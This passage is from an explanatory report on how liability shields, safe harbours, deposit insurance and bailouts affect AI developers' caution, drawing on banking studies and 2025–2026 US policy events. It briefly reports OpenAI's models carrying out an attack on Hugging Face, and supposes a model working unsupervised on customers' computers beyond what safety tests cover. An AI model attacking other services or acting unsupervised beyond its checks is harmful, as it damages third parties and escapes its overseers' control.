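Some proposals go further than a cap and offer a safe harbour, which protects developers completely if they meet certain conditions. Its effect on caution depends on how demanding those conditions are. In the worked example, a developer that could qualify by publishing a document would face no liability and would release its model early. If it had to do the six months of safety work to qualify, it would be unprotected if it released early, so it would still wait.

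SB 3444, the Illinois bill described earlier, is close to the first case because a developer that had not acted intentionally or recklessly could qualify by publishing two documents. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Those alternatives might require more than publishing documents, but a developer could choose the easiest option.

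Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the bill had no means of enforcing the safety plans. Its protection covered cases in which AI helped someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The law professor Anat Lior said that victims would find it very hard to prove that a developer had acted intentionally, and that courts don't usually require such proof for highly dangerous activities. Anthropic opposed the bill.

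The bill was still in committee in late March 2026. In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it had supported the bill as a step towards consistent national standards and did not support its safe harbour, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a stronger bill, SB 315, which the governor signed in July.

SB 315, the Illinois audit law mentioned earlier, applies to developers of models that earn more than $500m a year and needed massive computing power to train, as Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), notes that no other state had required outside audits of these companies. If Illinois ever offered developers a liability shield, it could reserve the shield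 for those that passed such an audit, which would be harder than posting a document on a website.

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, took a similar approach. An early version would have had the state license private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer could have used its certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Fathom promotes this kind of private auditor. The system could work well if certifiers were strict, but developers would choose and pay them, so a lenient certifier might win more customers. A certifier that misjudged a model might lose only its licence, perhaps years later, whereas an insurer loses money when it misjudges a customer.

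The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, is narrower. It covers AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work. Developers who publish technical details about how their models work and what the models do badly would be immune from many lawsuits over the tools' mistakes, except in cases of reckless or deliberate misconduct. The professional would remain responsible to the patient or client, and so would still have a reason to check the AI's advice. This arrangement makes more sense for a mistaken diagnosis than for a catastrophe whose victims have never dealt with the model's user.

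Lawmakers could also replace liability with penalties. They already do this for contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. The department pays all the damages these contractors owe, so lawsuits give them little reason to be careful. But the department can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their staff and directors can face criminal charges for knowingly breaking them. A regulator can impose such penalties before anyone is hurt, but it has to discover the violation first.

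Congress could also shield developers by overriding state law, which is the basis of most claims over harm from AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. The draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times's *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that they would also undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release.

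The draft's effect on liability would depend on how courts read the word "targeting". Ordinary negligence law would probably survive because it applies to everyone, but the draft would probably block the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which would make AI developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Developers would then have only the weaker incentive from negligence law, and states could not strengthen it for three years. Trahan does not seem to regard federal standards as a substitute for lawsuits, because four months later she proposed the CLAIM Act to make suing developers easier.

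The Senate draft that stalled in September would override state AI laws and, in exchange, create a power to block a release, which is stronger than disclosure and audits.

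## Deposit insurance and the loss of outside monitoring

A safety net that protects only a company's lenders or customers can still make the company less careful, because they have less reason to check what it is doing. The best evidence for this comes from deposit insurance, a promise to repay a bank's depositors if the bank fails.

### Why depositors watch banks

Suppose a bank has $100m of deposits and its owners have put in none of their own money. It can use the $100m to make either safe or risky one-year loans. The safe loans are certain to return $105m. The risky loans have a 90% chance of returning $110m and a 10% chance of returning only $50m. The risky loans return $104m on average, so the safe loans are better for society. Depositors want an average return of 3%.

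| Depositors | Owners' average profit from safe loans | Owners' average profit from risky loans |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured | $2m | $1m |
| Insured | $2m | $6.3m |

Uninsured depositors who see the bank making risky loans will demand almost 9% interest to make up for the chance of losing half their money. Safe loans are then more profitable for the owners. Insured depositors will accept 3% whichever loans the bank makes. The owners keep $7m if the risky loans succeed and lose nothing if they fail, while the insurer has to pay $53m one time in ten. As in the earlier AI example, a flat premium wouldn't change the owners' choice.

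Depositors can only punish risks that they notice. *Deposit Insurance* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2016) reviews theories of why some depositors monitor their banks. Depositors can withdraw their money at any time, and a failing bank pays whoever comes first, so those who spot a problem early get everything back. Bankers know this and manage their risks more carefully. Insurance removes that pressure. It also keeps incompetent bankers in business, because insured depositors no longer need to choose their bank carefully.

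But the same rule can cause a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw because they expect everyone else to. A run can ruin a sound bank, and a wave of them can deepen a recession. Deposit insurance prevents runs by removing the reason to hurry. Whether it makes banking safer overall depends partly on how well government examiners can replace depositors who no longer monitor their banks. Calomiris and Jaremski are doubtful, because examiners don't lose their own savings when they miss a problem.

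### The American state schemes

Between 1907 and 1917, eight US states passed laws to insure deposits. Most were farming states with many small banks. Member banks paid a small percentage of their deposits into a fund each year and could owe more in an emergency, but the state did not guarantee the fund. National banks, which had federal charters, could not join, so insured and uninsured banks often competed in the same area.

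*Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2016) uses this. It follows almost 11,000 banks from 1900 to 1920 in Kansas, Nebraska, South Dakota and five states without insurance. It first compares changes in insured banks with changes in national banks in the same state, since both depended on the same local economy. It then adjusts for the difference between state and national banks elsewhere in the region, in case state banks were changing differently even without insurance. The table shows the estimated effects. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

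| | Insured banks, relative to uninsured banks | National banks in insured states, relative to those elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits | +30.8% | −13.8% |
| Loans | +24.9% | −6.5% |
| Cash as a share of assets | −3.5 percentage points | +4.2 percentage points |
| Capital as a share of assets | −2.6 percentage points | +2.1 percentage points |

Insured banks therefore lent more and kept less in reserve. Their depositors also seem to have stopped monitoring them. Uninsured state banks lost deposits when they had lent out more of their assets or taken over more property from borrowers who could not repay, and gained deposits when they had more capital. These links almost disappeared at insured banks. Calomiris and Jaremski had no records of interest rates, so they could see where depositors moved their money but not what banks paid to attract it.

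The timing suggests that insurance caused the change. Nebraska and South Dakota both passed deposit insurance laws in 1909, but Nebraska's did not take effect until 1911 and South Dakota's until 1916. State banks there made their large gains on national banks only after the insurance took effect. If a local boom had produced both the laws and the growth, the gains should have come sooner.

How much risk the banks took depended on their opportunities for risky lending. Crop prices almost doubled between 1914 and 1919, as the First World War cut supplies from abroad, and insured banks lent heavily to farmers who were expanding. Differences between counties in how much the prices of their crops rose explain between a third and two thirds of the effects of insurance on deposits, loans and risk. A study that ended in 1914 would have found a much smaller problem. This resembles Trammell's argument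 that defences matter most when a developer has been holding back from a tempting risk.

Banks also took years to respond fully. Insurance raised lending by about 12.5% in the first two years and by about 30% after six, and cash reserves fell sharply only after six years. The economist Felipe Aldunate found faster growth in deposits but no extra risk, possibly because he compared banks just a year before and a year after insurance began, in three pairs of states. Calomiris and Jaremski attribute the difference to his smaller sample.

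After 1920, crop prices collapsed and farmers could not repay their loans. The insurance funds were far too small to cover the bank failures that followed. Sound banks made this worse by switching to national charters to avoid paying for weaker ones. All the schemes had shut down by 1930, and depositors lost money in every state except Texas.

Uninsured national banks in the insured states became more cautious, according to the estimates in the table, but they lost deposits to insured rivals that were taking more risk. By drawing deposits to those rivals, the guarantee could make the banking system riskier even though the uninsured banks had not lowered their standards.

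### Schemes that did less harm

Some earlier schemes had worked well. *Is Deposit Insurance Necessary?*, a 1990 article by Calomiris, describes groups of banks in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa that, before the Civil War, guaranteed each other's debts with no fixed limit. The guarantee left outsiders little reason to watch these banks, but it gave members a strong reason to watch each other. They did so through boards that could inspect a member and restrict what it did.

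Members of the later state schemes also paid for each other's failures, but much less. Kansas, for example, capped a bank's payments at 0.25% of its deposits a year. The number of members also mattered, because a bank that shares each loss with hundreds of others has little reason to pay for inspecting them. A small pool of AI developers, such as the one discussed earlier, would more closely resemble the early groups.

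Making insurance voluntary seems to have helped somewhat. Kansas let its state banks choose, and at least 35% stayed out. Calomiris and Jaremski estimate that insurance raised lending by about 9% there, compared with 16% in Nebraska and 30% in South Dakota, which both made it compulsory. They suggest the increase was smaller in Kansas because safe banks could leave instead of subsidizing risky ones. But the banks that stayed in the fund were weaker. By 1920, capital was about 17% of assets at the Kansas state banks that had opted out and 13% at those that had joined.

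Chung and Richardson (2006), in *Deposit Insurance Altered the Composition of Bank Suspensions during the 1920s*, found no difference between voluntary and compulsory schemes in how many banks closed. But they count South Dakota's scheme as voluntary, which could hide a difference if Calomiris and Jaremski are right that it was compulsory.

Chung and Richardson's main finding is more favourable to insurance. Once they allowed for economic conditions, about 2.5% of state banks closed each year with or without insurance. They used Federal Reserve records on why each bank closed between 1921 and 1929. In states without insurance, runs caused about 9% of closures and mismanagement about 44%. In states with insurance, runs caused 5% and mismanagement 47% in normal years, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

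The exception was the year before each state abandoned its scheme, when the rate rose to around 8%. Neighbouring states suffered similar economic shocks without panics on the same scale, so the schemes probably caused the crises or made them worse. Chung and Richardson's category of mismanagement also leaves out banks that took large risks without doing anything an examiner would call incompetent. Bad loans could therefore have been building up while insurance seemed harmless.

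Another exception is a private insurer that historians had overlooked. *Kansas' Experiment with Private Deposit Insurance* (Davison and Ramirez, 2021), published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), describes a company that Kansas bankers set up in 1909 because national banks could not join the state scheme. The company hired accountants to examine banks before insuring them. It charged twice as much for deposits that exceeded a bank's capital and surplus, so banks with less capital relative to their deposits paid a higher average rate. Shareholders of member banks also had to buy shares in the insurer.

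Davison and Ramirez found that banks in this scheme were no more likely to fail than other national banks. Smaller members took more risk, with capital ratios 12% to 18% lower, but membership attracted no extra deposits. Examinations and better pricing may have kept most banks careful. The finding may also mean very little, because the company stopped insuring deposits in 1922, before the worst years of the farm crisis.

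The discovery also creates a problem for *Stealing Deposits*, which treats national banks as uninsured. At its peak, the company covered about half of the national banks in Kansas. But it refused to insure banks in other states, where Calomiris and Jaremski found larger effects on lending. They also found that insured banks in Kansas lent more and held less capital in a comparison limited to state banks. If some of the comparison banks were secretly insured, the true effect of insurance may be larger than they estimated.

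### Normal times, crises and supervision

*How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu, 2012) compares 4,109 banks in 96 countries. It measures how large a fall in profits each bank could survive, how much its share price moved, and how much danger it posed to other banks. Banks in countries with generous insurance were riskier before the global financial crisis, from 2004 to 2006, but safer during it, from 2007 to 2009, probably because their depositors had less reason to panic. The harm in normal times was larger than the benefit in the crisis.

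Strong supervision improved the results in both periods. The study's measure of supervision included the power to replace a bank's managers, according to the World Bank's *Deposit Insurance and the Global Financial Crisis*, a summary by one of the study's three economists. A supervisor with that power can do more than a depositor, who can only withdraw money. Calomiris and Jaremski find that regulation has generally done little to limit the risks. They argue that governments often use deposit insurance to subsidize favoured borrowers, and that strict rules would remove that subsidy. Both findings could be right if good supervision works but the governments that offer the most generous guarantees are often unwilling to provide it.

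Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence than the state schemes, because a country may adopt deposit insurance when its banks are already becoming riskier. Their results are also mixed. Anginer and colleagues cite research that linked deposit insurance to lower bank risk in the European Union and to greater stability among American credit unions. Credit unions belong to their depositors, so no separate owners would profit from taking risks with depositors' savings.

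### Who watches AI developers

An AI developer has no depositors, but its customers, insurers, investors and business partners could lose money if something went wrong. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that these outsiders can reduce AI risks through insurance, audits, purchasing rules and the checks investors make before committing money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that governments buy only from AI developers that have explicit insurance. But it notes that some developers don't sell to governments, and says it is uncertain how far insurers, investors and business customers would fill that gap.

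Business customers are the closest match to depositors. According to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all limit what they owe a customer to 12 months of fees. Suppose a company pays $1m a year for an AI agent that gives its clients bad instructions, and the clients sue the company for $50m. The company could recover at most $1m from the developer, so it has good reason to check the agent before using it. It has much less reason if its general insurance would pay the $50m, at a premium that doesn't account for AI. Silent coverage, the accidental cover for AI described earlier, therefore works rather like deposit insurance.

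The new AI exclusions are removing that cover. They began taking effect as early as January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. This is the reverse of the state experiment, because a group that had protection is losing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that customers who know they would bear the losses would prefer audited models, which would give developers a reason to seek audits.

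Nobody seems to have measured whether this is happening. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports early signs that insurers consider a company's AI practices before offering cover, but people in the industry expect standard methods to take time. Customers might also respond by using less AI or ignoring a risk that seems remote.

Insurers can monitor a developer on its customers' behalf, but they may also insure it without checking its safety. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some insurers guaranteed complex investments built from loans. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that these guarantees spread the danger by making the investments look safer, and that insurers could have demanded more transparency instead. A developer that advertised its insurance as proof of safety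 could mislead customers in the same way.

This could also hurt more careful competitors. Kansas banks began advertising their private insurance in newspapers the day after the insurer opened. A developer with a large policy or a government guarantee could likewise win business from a rival that tested its models more thoroughly but had neither. The rival might then have less reason to stay cautious than the national banks had, because the national banks' uninsured depositors were still watching them.

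Bank depositors earn the same interest however well the bank's loans turn out, so they gain nothing when the bank gambles. Shareholders in an AI company, by contrast, share the profits if a risky release succeeds. They may therefore favour risks that a depositor would avoid, and protecting them from losses would remove only a weak restraint. The company's lenders have more to fear from a gamble because, like depositors, they earn a fixed return.

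### Which safety nets would stop outsiders checking

Safety nets that protect customers or lenders are the most likely to weaken outside monitoring. A cap on what customers can claim from a developer would strengthen monitoring, because customers would bear more of their own losses, but it would also make the developer less afraid of lawsuits. Defences fall between the two. A company that can quickly undo an AI agent's mistakes has less reason to investigate the agent before buying it, but it also has less to lose from those mistakes.

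A guarantee can be designed to leave some outsiders exposed to losses. *Banking system stability* (2025), a study of cybercrime laws, notes that limits on deposit insurance encourage uninsured creditors to keep monitoring banks. Trout and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI catastrophes, in which private insurers and the industry bear the first losses and the government pays only the excess, perhaps in return for security and transparency rules. The insurers would still have money at stake in every accident. But their incentive to prevent damage would stop growing once the government began to pay, so the amount covered privately would matter a great deal.

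### Where the comparison with banks fails

Depositors supply the money that a bank lends, so they can punish the bank by withdrawing it. Many potential victims of AI are not the developer's customers and have no such power. A safety net can't make them stop monitoring the developer, because they were not doing so before.

An AI developer's customers won't necessarily monitor it for dangers to the public. Depositors fear a bank's failure itself, but the harms that most worry an AI customer may be unrelated to those that most threaten the public. A law firm will want to know whether a model leaks confidential files, but has little reason to test whether it would help a stranger design a virus. The banking evidence therefore applies best to accidents that harm customers or lead to claims against them, and much less to catastrophes that begin with someone else's misuse.

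Outsiders also know less about AI models than depositors knew about banks. The banks in *Stealing Deposits* published figures for their loans, cash and capital, and depositors responded to them even in small farming towns. No comparable figure shows how dangerous a model is. A customer can try the model, but may lack the expertise or access to find its most dangerous abilities. Independent audits could supply some of this information, but people with no ties to the developer would still need a regulator or a court to act on it for them.

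## Bailouts and the expectation of government rescue

A government that insures bank deposits makes a written promise and usually charges the banks for it. Governments also pay after disasters without having promised to. They may lend to failing companies, clean up the damage or support the victims. The charity hazard described earlier is the carelessness that comes from expecting this free help.

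### Why governments struggle to refuse

Before a disaster, a government wants companies to believe that it will never rescue them, so that they take more care. After a disaster, refusing to help can't undo the damage, and it may put thousands of people out of work. A refusal would make the government's next promise more believable, but that benefit could be decades away. Companies can see this in advance, so they have little reason to believe the promise. Economists call this the Samaritan's dilemma. Trout concludes that a government can't credibly promise to abandon an essential industry or the victims of a major disaster.

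The prospect of a rescue can change a company's decision even if the rescue is uncertain. The developer in the worked example has $100bn to lose, and can earn an extra $0.6bn by releasing its model early and accepting a 1% chance of disaster. If it sees an even chance that the government would absorb all but $15bn of its loss, the expected cost of early release falls from $1bn to $0.575bn, so it releases the model. It would wait only if it put the chance of a rescue below about 47%. The government therefore has to persuade the developer that it will probably keep a promise not to rescue it, which is difficult if it has rescued companies before.

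Unlike a bailout, government relief for victims leaves the developer with as much to lose as before if it covers only damage beyond what the developer can afford. Relief makes the developer less careful only when it replaces damages the developer could have paid. Trout also counts emergency services as charity when a company relies on them to contain its own accident, as well as cheap loans or contracts that help an industry recover.

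### The American bank rescue of 2008

Between October 2008 and December 2009, the US Treasury invested $204.9bn in 707 banks and similar firms through the Capital Purchase Program. *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012) tested whether this made banks take more risk by comparing banks approved for the money with similar banks that were not. The paper used company filings to determine that 416 of 521 publicly traded banks applied and that the government approved 329 of them.

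The recession was changing lending everywhere, so Duchin and Sosyura needed to separate the banks' choices from changes in who wanted to borrow. Their mortgage records included rejected applications and each applicant's income and neighbourhood, which let them tell whether a bank had become more willing to make risky loans or had received riskier applications.

| Measure | Change at approved banks, relative to unapproved banks |
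|---|---|
| Share of applications accepted for mortgages that were large relative to income | +4.9 percentage points |
| Average interest yield on loans | +23.1% |
| Holdings of risky securities | +6.8% |
| Holdings of low-risk securities | −11.2% |
| Capital as a share of assets | +13.6% |
| Risk of default | +21.4% |

Approved banks did not lend noticeably more, but they lent to riskier borrowers. The added risk from these loans and from riskier securities more than offset the benefit of the banks' extra capital.

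Regulators' capital ratios did not show the extra risk, because they depend on how much a bank lends and on broad classes of asset, such as mortgages or government bonds. If a bank replaces a $200,000 mortgage to someone who earns $100,000 with a $200,000 mortgage to someone who earns $40,000, the new borrower is more likely to default, but the ratio stays the same. Most of the extra risk that Duchin and Sosyura found came from changes like this within a single class of asset. The banks' share prices did become more volatile, so investors seem to have noticed the risk.

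An AI developer could likewise improve its published safety results while becoming more dangerous. For example, its tests might show every year that its chatbot refuses more often to explain how to make a virus, while the developer lets the same model work unsupervised for days on customers' computers, which the tests don't cover. The developer wouldn't have to cheat, because the chatbot would refuse more often, just as the banks did hold more capital. Outsiders might find the danger harder to spot than in banking, because a bank's investors worry about its default, while a model's danger to strangers may hardly affect the developer's share price.

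The evidence fits moral hazard better than two other explanations, that the government pressed banks to help riskier borrowers or that the new capital let them buy risky assets that were temporarily cheap. Fifty-one approved banks never took the capital and so faced none of the programme's rules, yet their risk rose by about as much as that of the banks that took it. Approval gave them only a sign that the government considered them worth saving. The riskier assets also led to larger losses, so they were not bargains. Risk increased most at larger banks, which had the most reason to expect another rescue.

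The government might still have chosen banks that were about to become riskier anyway. Duchin and Sosyura partly addressed this by using banks' local connections to politicians on the House finance committees, which could help a bank win approval. The results held up, though this method works only if the connections didn't affect a bank's risk in some other way. The study also covers only a short period during a crisis. Part of the gap arose because unapproved banks became more cautious about mortgages, perhaps because they learned from a refusal that nobody would save them.

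A comparison between banks also can't measure the programme's effect on the whole financial system. If the programme prevented a collapse, the banks that the government turned down benefited too. The programme could therefore have made the system safer in 2009 while making the approved banks more reckless than their rivals.

Duchin and Sosyura left 17 of the largest banks out of their main results, partly because regulators had reportedly asked those banks to join the bailout, but including them gave similar results. Luca Del Viva and colleagues studied 22 of the largest banks from 1980 to 2014, according to Esade's *Risky business*. After the rescue, shares in these banks behaved more like lottery tickets, with frequent small losses and a small chance of a huge gain. This supports the idea that rescued firms gamble more, but it doesn't measure the kind of gamble that matters most here, because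 an early AI release can have nearly the opposite pattern, with a likely gain and a small chance of disaster.

### How a rescue could make a firm more careful

A company that expects to fail anyway has little to lose by taking risks. The prospect of a rescue can make it more careful by raising its chance of survival. Levy Yeyati and Cordella (1999) call this the "value effect" in *Bank Bailouts*. They show in theory that it can outweigh moral hazard if a central bank commits in advance to rescue banks only in certain circumstances, such as a severe recession.

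Suppose that the developer in the worked example would pay its extra $0.6bn to shareholders immediately, and that there is a 50% chance of a recession next year that would ruin it whatever it did. It can then expect to keep only $50bn of its $100bn on average. Releasing early adds a 1% chance of losing that, an expected loss of $0.5bn, which is less than the $0.6bn gain, so it releases early. If the government promises to save it from the recession, it has the full $100bn to protect. The expected loss from releasing early rises to $1bn, so it waits. The promise would backfire if it also covered disasters that the developer caused. The government must therefore be able to tell bad luck from bad decisions, and a failing company has a strong incentive to blame bad luck.

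Careful firms can also fail because of other firms' mistakes. *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance* (Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski, 2014) argues that protecting banks from such contagion can make them more prudent, because their own care is then more likely to keep them in business. The effect matters most when contagion is likely and banks gain little from the rescue. AI developers face a similar danger if one company's accident turns the public against all of them. A developer might invest more in safety if it knew that it could keep operating after a rival's accident. But it would also have less reason to police its rivals, the way nuclear companies began policing each other after Three Mile Island.

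The terms of a rescue can matter as much as the money. Duchin and Sosyura describe research on Germany, where regulators forced new capital on the weakest 7% of banks and watched them closely. Those banks generally took less risk afterwards, though mainly outside crises. Their treatment was closer to a warning than to the sign of confidence that American banks received when they were approved for government aid.

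Germany also provides a test of what happens when firms lose a guarantee. Its savings banks belong to local governments and lend mainly to households and smaller companies. Public guarantees protected these banks, and private banks complained that this was unfair competition. In July 2001, the European Union ordered an end to the guarantees, and Germany phased them out for new debts by July 2005. The change came from a legal case rather than a financial crisis, so its effects are easier to identify than those of the American rescue.

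*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2010) followed the savings banks and their business borrowers from 1996 to 2006. After the decision, the banks stopped lending to their riskiest customers. The average borrower's financial health score improved by 7.5%, the average loan shrank by 17.2%, and interest rates rose by 0.46 percentage points. The banks that had taken the most risk changed the most. Over the same years, borrowers at a comparison group of German banks that had never had the guarantee became riskier, because the country was in recession. Investors also demanded higher interest on savings banks' bonds as soon as the decision came out, which suggests they had started to worry about being repaid.

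*Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* reaches the opposite conclusion about the same savings banks. It also finds that their borrowing became more expensive, but attributes this to Germany's regional state banks, which had lost their own guarantees and passed on their higher costs. In this account, the savings banks then took more risk because they had less future profit to protect, as the value effect would predict. Gropp and colleagues used detailed borrower records and a comparison group, so their result is hard to dismiss. But the dispute makes the German case weaker evidence for moral hazard than their study alone would suggest.

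The savings banks were also small, with average assets of €1.8bn. Gropp and colleagues see this as an advantage for their study because people could believe the government would let a small bank fail. Removing a written guarantee from a giant bank might change little if everyone still expected a rescue. The same problem would arise with the largest AI developers.

### Public backstops and terrorism insurance

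If a government can't convincingly refuse to help, it can instead announce which losses it will cover, and charge for that coverage. The US government does this for floods and terrorism, and did it for nuclear accidents before it shifted most of that cost to the industry.

Trout notes that the National Flood Insurance Program has struggled to set the right prices and manage its finances. These problems would probably have caused moral hazard, except that people who insure against natural disasters tend to be worriers who also take more precautions. Governments can't count on the same caution from AI companies, many of which have optimistic founders who seek out risk.

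Terrorism insurance shows why a public backstop can be needed and why pricing it badly is dangerous. When insurers withdrew after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the lack of cover halted construction projects and grounded aircraft, according to Trout and colleagues. The government set up the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which insures insurers against very large losses. The program charges them nothing in advance and collects essentially flat payments only after an attack, much as the nuclear pool does after an accident.

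Trout cites a 2011 study by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky that compared the programme with similar ones in other developed countries and found signs of moral hazard among American insurers. The public would lose more if a backstop made insurers of AI developers careless, because they could help prevent accidents by inspecting their customers' work, while terrorism insurers have limited influence over whether an attack happens.

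Trout also credits the programme with reducing charity hazard. It drew private insurers back into the market, as intended. With a predictable limit on their losses, they were willing to cover damage that taxpayers might otherwise have had to pay for. Price-Anderson brought private insurers into nuclear power in much the same way. This argument is strongest where the alternative is an unplanned rescue that nobody has paid for. If companies would otherwise have borne the losses themselves, the backstop would be a subsidy.

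An unplanned rescue seems likely after a large enough AI disaster. Trout and colleagues suggest that a catastrophe with about $100bn of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it slowed the economy and insurers suddenly withdrew. A government facing such losses would be under enormous pressure to act. If it agreed a backstop beforehand, it could demand safety measures in return, while developers still had something to gain by accepting them.

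### Would the US government rescue an AI developer?

Trout gives two conditions for charity hazard in AI. The possible disasters must be large enough to force the government to respond, and the industry must seem too important to lose. Trout considers the first condition met until experts can rule out the worst dangers, such as a criminal using AI to make a biological weapon. By 2025, the second seemed increasingly likely to be met, because administrations of both parties had come to see AI as critical to the economy and national security.

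The possibility became a public dispute that November, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", as Tangermann reports in *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*. According to Storyboard18, a federal guarantee would make borrowing cheaper and let OpenAI borrow more for each dollar of its own money. Suppose lenders would normally provide $7bn towards a $10bn data centre, leaving the company to find $3bn. If a guarantee persuaded them to lend $9bn, the company would need only $1bn. It could then build three data centres with the same $3bn, and would lose less of its own money if one failed. This could lead to more AI development even if the company tested each model as carefully as before.

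Friar soon said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler, 2025) quotes her revised statement that building industrial capacity required both the private sector and the government to play their part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. But OpenAI had also asked the government to extend manufacturing incentives to data centres (Tom's Hardware, 2025).

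In *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren described a familiar pattern in which companies borrow heavily, make risky bets and then demand a bailout to prevent a crash. In a later letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), she called tax credits and loan guarantees important tools for critical industries, but objected to leaving taxpayers with the risk while executives and investors keep the profits.

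David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout and said that if one company failed, others would take its place. Albergotti (2025) similarly argues in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that no technology company is too big to fail, because failure is normal in Silicon Valley. These are good reasons not to rescue a single developer whose customers can switch to a rival, but they are much weaker if several developers fail together.

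The banks in Duchin and Sosyura's study mainly added risks that would hurt many banks at once, which is when a government is most likely to help. AI developers that all borrow heavily in expectation of the same boom would be in a similar position. A shared failure among them no longer seems far-fetched. In October 2026, worries about AI spending set off a worldwide fall in technology shares, and Meta's shares plunged after it began spending more cash than it brought in. Ruberry (2026) reports in *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed a risk to the whole economy.

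Businesses also increasingly depend on these companies. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. If one of the three main providers suddenly shut down, thousands of companies could lose a service they use every day. That gives the government a reason to keep the service running, but not necessarily to protect the owners. A rival or the government could take over a bankrupt developer's models and data centres. If the developer in the worked example expected its shareholders to lose everything in such a takeover, it would still have $100bn at stake and would wait.

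Some of the administration's later behaviour makes its refusal harder to believe. *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that by November 2026, Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies. A government that owned shares in a developer would lose money if the developer failed, so it would have another reason to step in. Later that month, Trump intervened to restore Jensen Huang as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the company's shares rose sharply. *'Too Big to Fail'?* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that critics saw this as the first government bailout of the AI industry. Restoring an executive is very different from paying a company's debts, but it may have encouraged investors to expect more help in a real crisis.

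*How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) uses the word "bailout" even more loosely, for a bill that it says is full of gifts to the AI industry. These subsidies could speed up AI development, but they differ from a rescue because a company can receive them and still go bankrupt. The Revolving Door Project (2026), in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, urges Democrats to reject public money for a rescue in all circumstances. Such a promise might make investors more cautious, but politicians can change their minds in a crisis.

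### Rescue or crackdown after an accident

Most of the argument over OpenAI concerned a company that might run out of money, not one that had hurt people. A government might rescue a developer in a recession but punish it for causing a disaster, so the developer would still have good reason to test its models.

American officials have taken a hard line on liability for harm caused by AI. In September 2026, Scott Bessent said that the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). He accused the companies of wanting protection from lawsuits while warning that AI might cause human extinction, and said that they could slow down whenever they wanted. He also held OpenAI's management responsible for its models' attack on Hugging Face. However, he made these statements before any catastrophe, when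 it is easier for the government to take a tough line.

Trout points out that an accident might bring a crackdown instead of a rescue. After the Fukushima disaster, for example, Japan shut down nearly all its nuclear reactors for several years. The more likely developers think a crackdown is, the less they can count on a bailout.

But a government can also restrict the companies it rescues. The American bank programme limited executive pay, dividends and share buybacks, and the approved banks still took more risk. A developer that expected stricter rules after a disaster might even rush to release its models before the rules took effect. Fear of a crackdown therefore offsets charity hazard best when the company's owners expect to lose their investment.

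The 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, in which an oil rig exploded and caused a huge spill in the Gulf of Mexico, gives some idea of how the US government treats companies that have clearly caused harm. Trout looks at the case briefly and concludes that the government gave the companies little charity. The companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services and money during the response, even if they eventually paid the government back. Trout calls for more research into how often governments help companies in this position.

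An AI disaster could be harder to handle this way. Everyone knew which well was leaking, but investigators might take months to trace a cyberattack to a particular model. By then, the government might already have lent money to the developer responsible. It would also struggle to recover its costs if the damage exceeded the developer's assets.

The two kinds of failure could also happen together. If one developer's model caused a catastrophe, investors might stop lending to the whole industry, and careful developers could go bankrupt along with the careless one. By the logic of the value effect, a promise to help only the innocent companies could encourage caution, because each developer would have more to lose by causing the disaster itself. To keep that promise, the government would need to identify the developer responsible quickly and let its owners lose everything, even if the government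 kept the company's models running.

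## How AI developers have responded to outside defences so far

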